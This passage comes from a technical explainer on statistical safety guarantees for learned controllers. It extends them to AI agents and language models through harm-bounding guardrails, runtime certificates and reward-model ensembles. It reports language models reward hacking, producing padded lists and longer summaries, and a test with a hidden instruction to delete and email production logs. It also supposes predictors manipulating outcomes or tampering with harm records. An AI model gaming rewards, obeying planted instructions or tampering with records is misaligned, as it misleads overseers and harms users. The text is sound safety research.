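The simpler methods didn't fail in the drone simulation, because the other drones had trained among neighbours that avoid collisions and hardly reacted to the policy change. No method had a collision in the 100 test runs per episode, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the probability of a collision in an episode. The method also depends on a correct κ. The proof that the radius settles requires κ below 1/3, so it doesn't guarantee the steady radius observed in the drone simulation, where κ was 0.6.

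A faster policy heats the cart's brakes more, which has the same effect on the old calibration as a pedestrian reacting to the cart would. The engineer should raise the speed cap in small steps and check coverage after each one. Errors that grow right after a policy change indicate this failure. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) also transfers guarantees across policy changes by bounding the worst-case shift. It notes that adaptive conformal methods generally don't provide probabilistic guarantees for control.

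### Margins that leave no plan

Margins can grow along the prediction until no value satisfies the tightened limits. In the earlier example without feedback, where errors grow by 10% per step, this happens at step 17.

The engineer can anticipate infeasibility by recording the narrowest tightened range in each plan. With several models, the record should also show which model made the plan infeasible, because in the filter of Gronauer and colleagues a single network whose prediction breaks a constraint makes the whole problem infeasible. Feedback in the prediction, a shorter horizon with a suitable terminal set, or more data can widen the tightened range to some extent. Reducing the margin just to make the solver succeed removes the protection the margin provides.

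If the design comes with a proof of recursive feasibility, failure to find a plan is a warning. The real error exceeded its bound, another assumption was false, or the solver missed a plan that existed.

### Solver errors

A safety proof covers plans that satisfy the equations and limits, but a numerical solver may return one that satisfies them only approximately. If the solver scales a 100 m hall to the range from 0 to 1 and accepts constraint errors of 0.001, the plan may exceed its limit by 10 cm. A solver that runs out of time may return states that don't follow from the planned actions. Constraints checked only at each time step may also miss an obstacle between steps. At 10 m/s and 0.1 s per step, the cart moves 1 m between checks, so a gate 0.5 m thick could lie between two positions that both satisfy the constraints.

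Softened constraints make failures harder to notice, because the solver can report success even when its solution violates a constraint. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore check how much each solution violates the constraints before using it to enlarge the terminal set.

A separate program takes the actions the solver returns, predicts the states again with a finer time step, and checks every tightened limit. If the plan fails, the controller acts as if the solver had returned no plan and uses the fallback. The engineer adds the permitted numerical error to the margin used to tighten the limits, and records how often the check rejects a plan the solver accepted.

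### Accepting a new policy

When learning produces a new policy, the engineer has to decide whether to replace the old one. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, make this decision with a statistical test on runs recorded under the old policy, so they don't have to run the new policy first.

The test corrects for the difference between the policies by importance sampling. For each recorded run, it multiplies the cost by the product, over all steps, of

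(probability of the recorded action under the new policy) / (its probability under the old policy).

Runs that the new policy would produce more often therefore count more. Let ρ̂ be the mean of the n weighted costs and s their standard deviation. The upper bound on the new policy's expected cost is

ρ̂ + t · s/√n,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With k separate safety costs and an allowed error probability δ, each bound may fail with probability δ/k, and by the union bound they all hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm accepts the candidate only if every bound is within its threshold. Otherwise it keeps the old policy.

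Suppose the cart has two safety costs, one for hitting the wall and one for stopping on the level crossing, and δ is 5%. For the wall, the threshold is 0.05, and the weighted costs have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14. With 400 runs the bound is 0.034, so the candidate passes if it also meets the threshold for the crossing. With 50 runs the bound is 0.060, so the old policy stays in use.

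Berducci and Grosu tried the test on a simulated cart that balances a pole. With a well-chosen learning rate, ordinary learning improved faster than learning with the test. At ten times that rate, performance fluctuated wildly under ordinary learning but remained stable with the test. Five runs per setting are enough to illustrate the benefit but too few to verify the stated error probability.

The test has several weaknesses when failures are rare. It assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when nearly all costs are zero. If no recorded run contains a violation, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the test accepts any candidate, even after only ten runs. With ten failure-free runs of the candidate itself, the zero-failure bound on its failure probability would still be 26%. The weights can also become very large. If the candidate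 is 1.2 times as likely as the old policy to take each of 20 recorded actions, that run gets a weight of about 38. The test also requires the old policy to choose its actions partly at random, which an ordinary MPC controller doesn't do.

The algorithm also tests successive candidates on the same held-out runs until one passes, and the error probability doesn't account for these repeated attempts. The 300-run test has the same problem if engineers use it repeatedly. If ten controllers each have a true violation rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will complete 300 runs without a violation. Engineers should divide δ among the planned attempts or collect new test runs for each candidate.

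Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar bias in *Conformal Policy Control*. An engineer who estimates the risk of many candidates and picks the most aggressive one that looks safe favours candidates whose risk the data understate. Their method limits how much more likely any action can be under the deployed policy than under the safe policy. It starts with a strict limit and relaxes it only while the estimated risk, corrected for limited data, stays within the tolerance. Under its stability assumptions, the method guarantees a bound on the expected loss. They tested it on question answering and molecular design, not on physical controllers.

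### Questions for a reviewer

| Claim | Assumption it rests on | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The margin covers 95% of errors | Test errors resemble those in use | Coverage near the limit, on runs with the new controller |
| The tube contains the whole run | Predicted errors build up as real ones do | Whole-run coverage on held-out data, with the number of independent runs |
| Disagreement reveals unfamiliar conditions | The models don't share the error | Errors and disagreement in conditions left out of training |
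| Fewer than 1% of runs break the limit | Runs are independent and typical of use | At least 299 runs without a violation, and a list of all controllers tested |
| A safe plan always exists | The error bound holds and the solver's plans are valid | Fallback log, longest series of failures, separate check of each plan |
| The new policy is as safe as the old one | The test has enough data and accounts for repeated attempts | Acceptance rule fixed in advance, number of candidates, new test runs |

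## Applying the method to AI agents and language models

The models in the earlier sections predicted motion. The same method can bound the probability that an AI agent's next action does harm, in which case each plausible model is a theory about the world that gives every action a probability of doing harm. It can also keep a language model from exploiting errors in a learned estimate of human preferences, where each plausible model is a neural network that scores answers.

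### A bound from the plausible theories

Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a folder, and there are three theories about the files in it:

| Theory | Harm probability | Posterior now | Posterior after more checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are duplicates | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Another program still uses them | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| They are the only copy | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if the highest harm probability among the plausible theories exceeds a threshold C. In the folder example, the top theory has weight 0.7. If a theory counts as plausible when it has at least 10% of that weight, the cutoff is 0.07 and the highest harm probability is 0.02. At 5%, the cutoff falls to 0.035, all three theories count, and the highest harm probability rises to 0.6.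 After more checks, only the first theory counts at either percentage, and its harm probability is 0.001. With C = 0.01, the agent may delete the folder only after the checks.

The paper's own rule is slightly stricter. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. In this example, the rule selects the same theories as before at both α = 10% and α = 5%.

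The bound can be less cautious than a simple average because it excludes theories below the 10% cutoff, however much harm they predict. Before the checks, the average harm probability is 0.036, so a guardrail with C = 0.03 would block the deletion if it used the average. It would allow the deletion if it used the worst theory above the cutoff.

### What the theorem assumes

By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is at least the true harm probability for every action at every time. The observations need not be independent, which matters because an agent's actions influence what it observes.

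The proof uses the posterior weight of the true theory. If the data come from that theory, the expected value of 1/weight never increases from one observation to the next. By Ville's inequality, the probability that 1/weight ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight never falls below δ times the prior. Because the weights of all theories add up to at most 1, any theory with weight α or more is in the plausible set. The true theory therefore stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, provided α is at most δ times its prior weight.

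With equal priors of 1/3 in the folder example, α = 10% gives a confidence of less than 70%, and α = 5% gives less than 85%. A confidence of 95% requires α below 1.67%. That α gives 0.6 before the checks and 0.001 after them. If the true theory is one of a million equally probable ones, 95% confidence requires α below 0.000005%.

The theorem also requires that the true theory be on the list and that the posteriors be exact. If the folder contains an encryption key and no theory on the list includes that possibility, the calculation won't reveal it. Bengio and colleagues add that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

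A simpler result holds for independent observations. The guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, which gives a bound of 0.6 before the checks and 0.001 after them. This bound is eventually valid, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten possible actions. A hidden list of ten bits determines each action's average reward, so there are 1,024 equally probable theories. The agent tries to earn high rewards, but a reward above a set limit makes the game explode and kills the agent. Otherwise, the game lasts at most 25 steps.

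Across 10,000 episodes per guardrail, the results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over all theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α below 0.005%, where the agent could probably do very little.

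With a large α, the bound was at or above the true harm probability more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, where the bound mattered most, it was usually too low.

Many deaths occurred at C = 0.1 even when the guardrail used the true theory, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps compounds to a 93% risk over an episode.

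### A limit for the whole task

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) bounds the probability that an agent does irreversible harm at any point in a task. An engineer describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files. The method then uses logs to count how often each tool call led from one situation to another.

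The confidence set contains all transition probabilities close enough to the logged frequencies. Suppose a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and the harmful one never occurred in 1,000 logged calls. With 100 combinations of situation and call to estimate at 95% joint confidence, the set still includes harm probabilities up to 6.4%. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, the method assumes the worst result the engineer has listed.

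The method works backwards from the end of the task to find the highest probability of harm that any sequence of permitted calls could produce. It then forbids calls one at a time until this probability is within the budget. The bound holds for any language model behind the filter, so an engineer can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

In a simulated file system, some episodes contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, seven controllers, six of them built on small language models, caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of episodes. With the filter, none caused harm in 1,050 episodes, so the average rate is at most 0.29% with 95% confidence. The largest model still completed 55.3% of its tasks. A filter that treated the logged frequencies as exact certified zero risk because the logged data contained no harm, but an adversarial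 controller caused harm every time with this filter.

These results depend on describing the situation well enough to predict what each call will do. When Baheri and Wei removed information about whether the agent had confirmation, their statistical test detected a problem in four of seven cases, so passing the test doesn't prove that a description is complete.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

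A guardrail that uses a learned predictor also depends on that predictor being reliable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, as a guardrail for other AI systems. Scientist AI can reject questions with an extremely improbable premise, because probabilities conditioned on such a premise become unreliable.

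*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the safety argument for the predictor. Its guardrail calculates how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of harm compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a threshold. For example, if releasing the answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds increase by 2.3.

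The paper's theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by C_bad · R_shell. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training makes some predictors more likely than others. C_bad is the factor by which training may increase that share. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 100, the bound is one in 10,000. The paper argues that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false predictions.

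A capable predictor might learn to influence the world so that its predictions come true. Training it on a fixed dataset, without ever rewarding a prediction for its consequences, is meant to prevent this. This safeguard addresses deliberate deception more than the predictor's ignorance. Bengio and colleagues say their theorem does not establish whether the data are good enough for even an ideal predictor to recognise a hazard.

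### Ensembles of reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. Developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. As training continues, the language model may exploit errors in the reward model, just as a planner can exploit errors in a dynamics model. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

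*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. An answer with scores 7, 7 and 2 has a mean of 5.33, so it beats one with scores 5, 5 and 5 when the mean is used. It loses 2 to 5 when the minimum is used, and 2.56 to 5 when the variance is penalized with λ = 0.5.

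The study used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its preference labels. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance between its scores showed no overoptimisation even with 12,500 answers per question, but taking the mean did when labels were wrong.

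In reinforcement learning, both cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They compared ensembles of reward models that started from the same pretrained network with ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately. In a summarisation task, they used best-of-n sampling to select summaries, and a larger reward model compared these with the original model's summaries. It preferred the selected summaries in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model was used for selection, 87.3% with the shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with the separate-pretraining ensemble.

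Even pretraining the ensemble's reward models separately didn't prevent reward hacking. In one dataset of human preferences, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After a language model was trained against the ensemble, about 50% of its answers did. In one task, summaries became twice as long. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models gave these changes higher scores, so measuring their disagreement didn't reveal the problem.

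The two studies also disagree about the best rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse and that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Coste and colleagues used an artificial judge, which may explain part of the difference, since a neural network's preferences are probably easier for other networks to learn than people's are. Their results are good evidence about errors on which reward models disagree, but weaker evidence about errors the models share.

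### Later work on reward uncertainty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula for the cautious reward:

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average is over the plausible scores r and a smaller β means more caution. For scores of 7, 7 and 2, a very large β gives the mean, 5.33. At β = 10 the result is 5.04, at β = 1 it is 3.09, and as β approaches zero it approaches the minimum, 2. For large β, the formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. It helps an engineer choose a degree of caution but can't correct scores that are all wrong in the same way.

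Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three output layers and found that it performed similarly to three full networks. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that add small trainable components throughout a shared network (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with only separate output layers.

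*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. They attributed this partly to the ensemble members sharing a pretrained network. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises answers whose internal features are far from those of answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. This can catch an unfamiliar answer that every reward model scores highly, but it also penalises good answers that are unusual.

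*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty to best-of-n sampling, subtracting a multiple of a learned uncertainty estimate from each answer's score. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data can increase reward hacking when the model later learns online, if it then produces answers unlike those data.

### Which parts of the control argument are missing

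Confidence sets, worst-case planning and cautious penalties all apply to AI agents and language models. The safety proof for the cart also needed a measurable limit, a terminal set and a known fallback, and these are harder to find for an AI agent.

Reward scores have no physical unit, unlike the distance to a wall, which can be measured in metres. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that preference data determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same question. A reward model could add 100 to its scores for every answer to one question without changing its predicted preferences, but its scores for that question would then no longer affect the minimum over an ensemble. They therefore trained each model to keep its scores centred near zero. This makes the scores comparable but doesn't determine which scores are safe.

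Harm is also difficult to measure. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite text. It proves that a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no algorithm can, a program that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and no amount of data removes this conservatism. The proof doesn't show how often a practical guardrail would make mistakes.

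Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2024 paper that nobody has to write down an exact limit, because the theories can include several interpretations of harm and the guardrail uses the most cautious plausible one. They acknowledge that while the recording system works, "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" predict the same data, so both interpretations remain plausible. If tampering with the records is harm under the true theory, a guardrail with a small enough α can still act to prevent the first attempt.

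Bengio and colleagues' theorem has no counterpart to the terminal set, so an agent could take a series of harmless steps into a situation with no safe way out. In their bandit game, the episode ended when the guardrail blocked every action, but a cart moving towards a wall would keep moving.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, reply that an engineer can often define failure by its results in the world. For a shopping agent, they measure the margin as the budget minus the cart total. They then train one network both to estimate whether the agent can still avoid failure and to choose recovery actions. The trained network provides learned versions of the terminal set and the fallback.

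With a $50 budget, the shopping guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o without special training. In a simulated driving task, the learned recovery policy reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, reached the goal in 39.5%. The network often overestimated its ability to recover, so its estimate of the safe set lacks the guarantee that a proven terminal set would give.

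A language model's usual fallback is to refuse, which is often safe when the system only answers questions. Baheri and Wei's filter can halt and hand control to a person. They assume that halting is always safe, which is reasonable for a file system but false for a moving car. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that frequent unnecessary stopping doesn't resolve the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and recommends reporting task success and recovery success alongside false alarms.

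Pandya and colleagues' recovery policy avoids the need to stop, but training it requires a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to harm. They describe building such a simulator as an open problem for many kinds of agent. A simulator can add up the prices in a shopping cart, but simulating how a misleading email will affect its reader is much harder.
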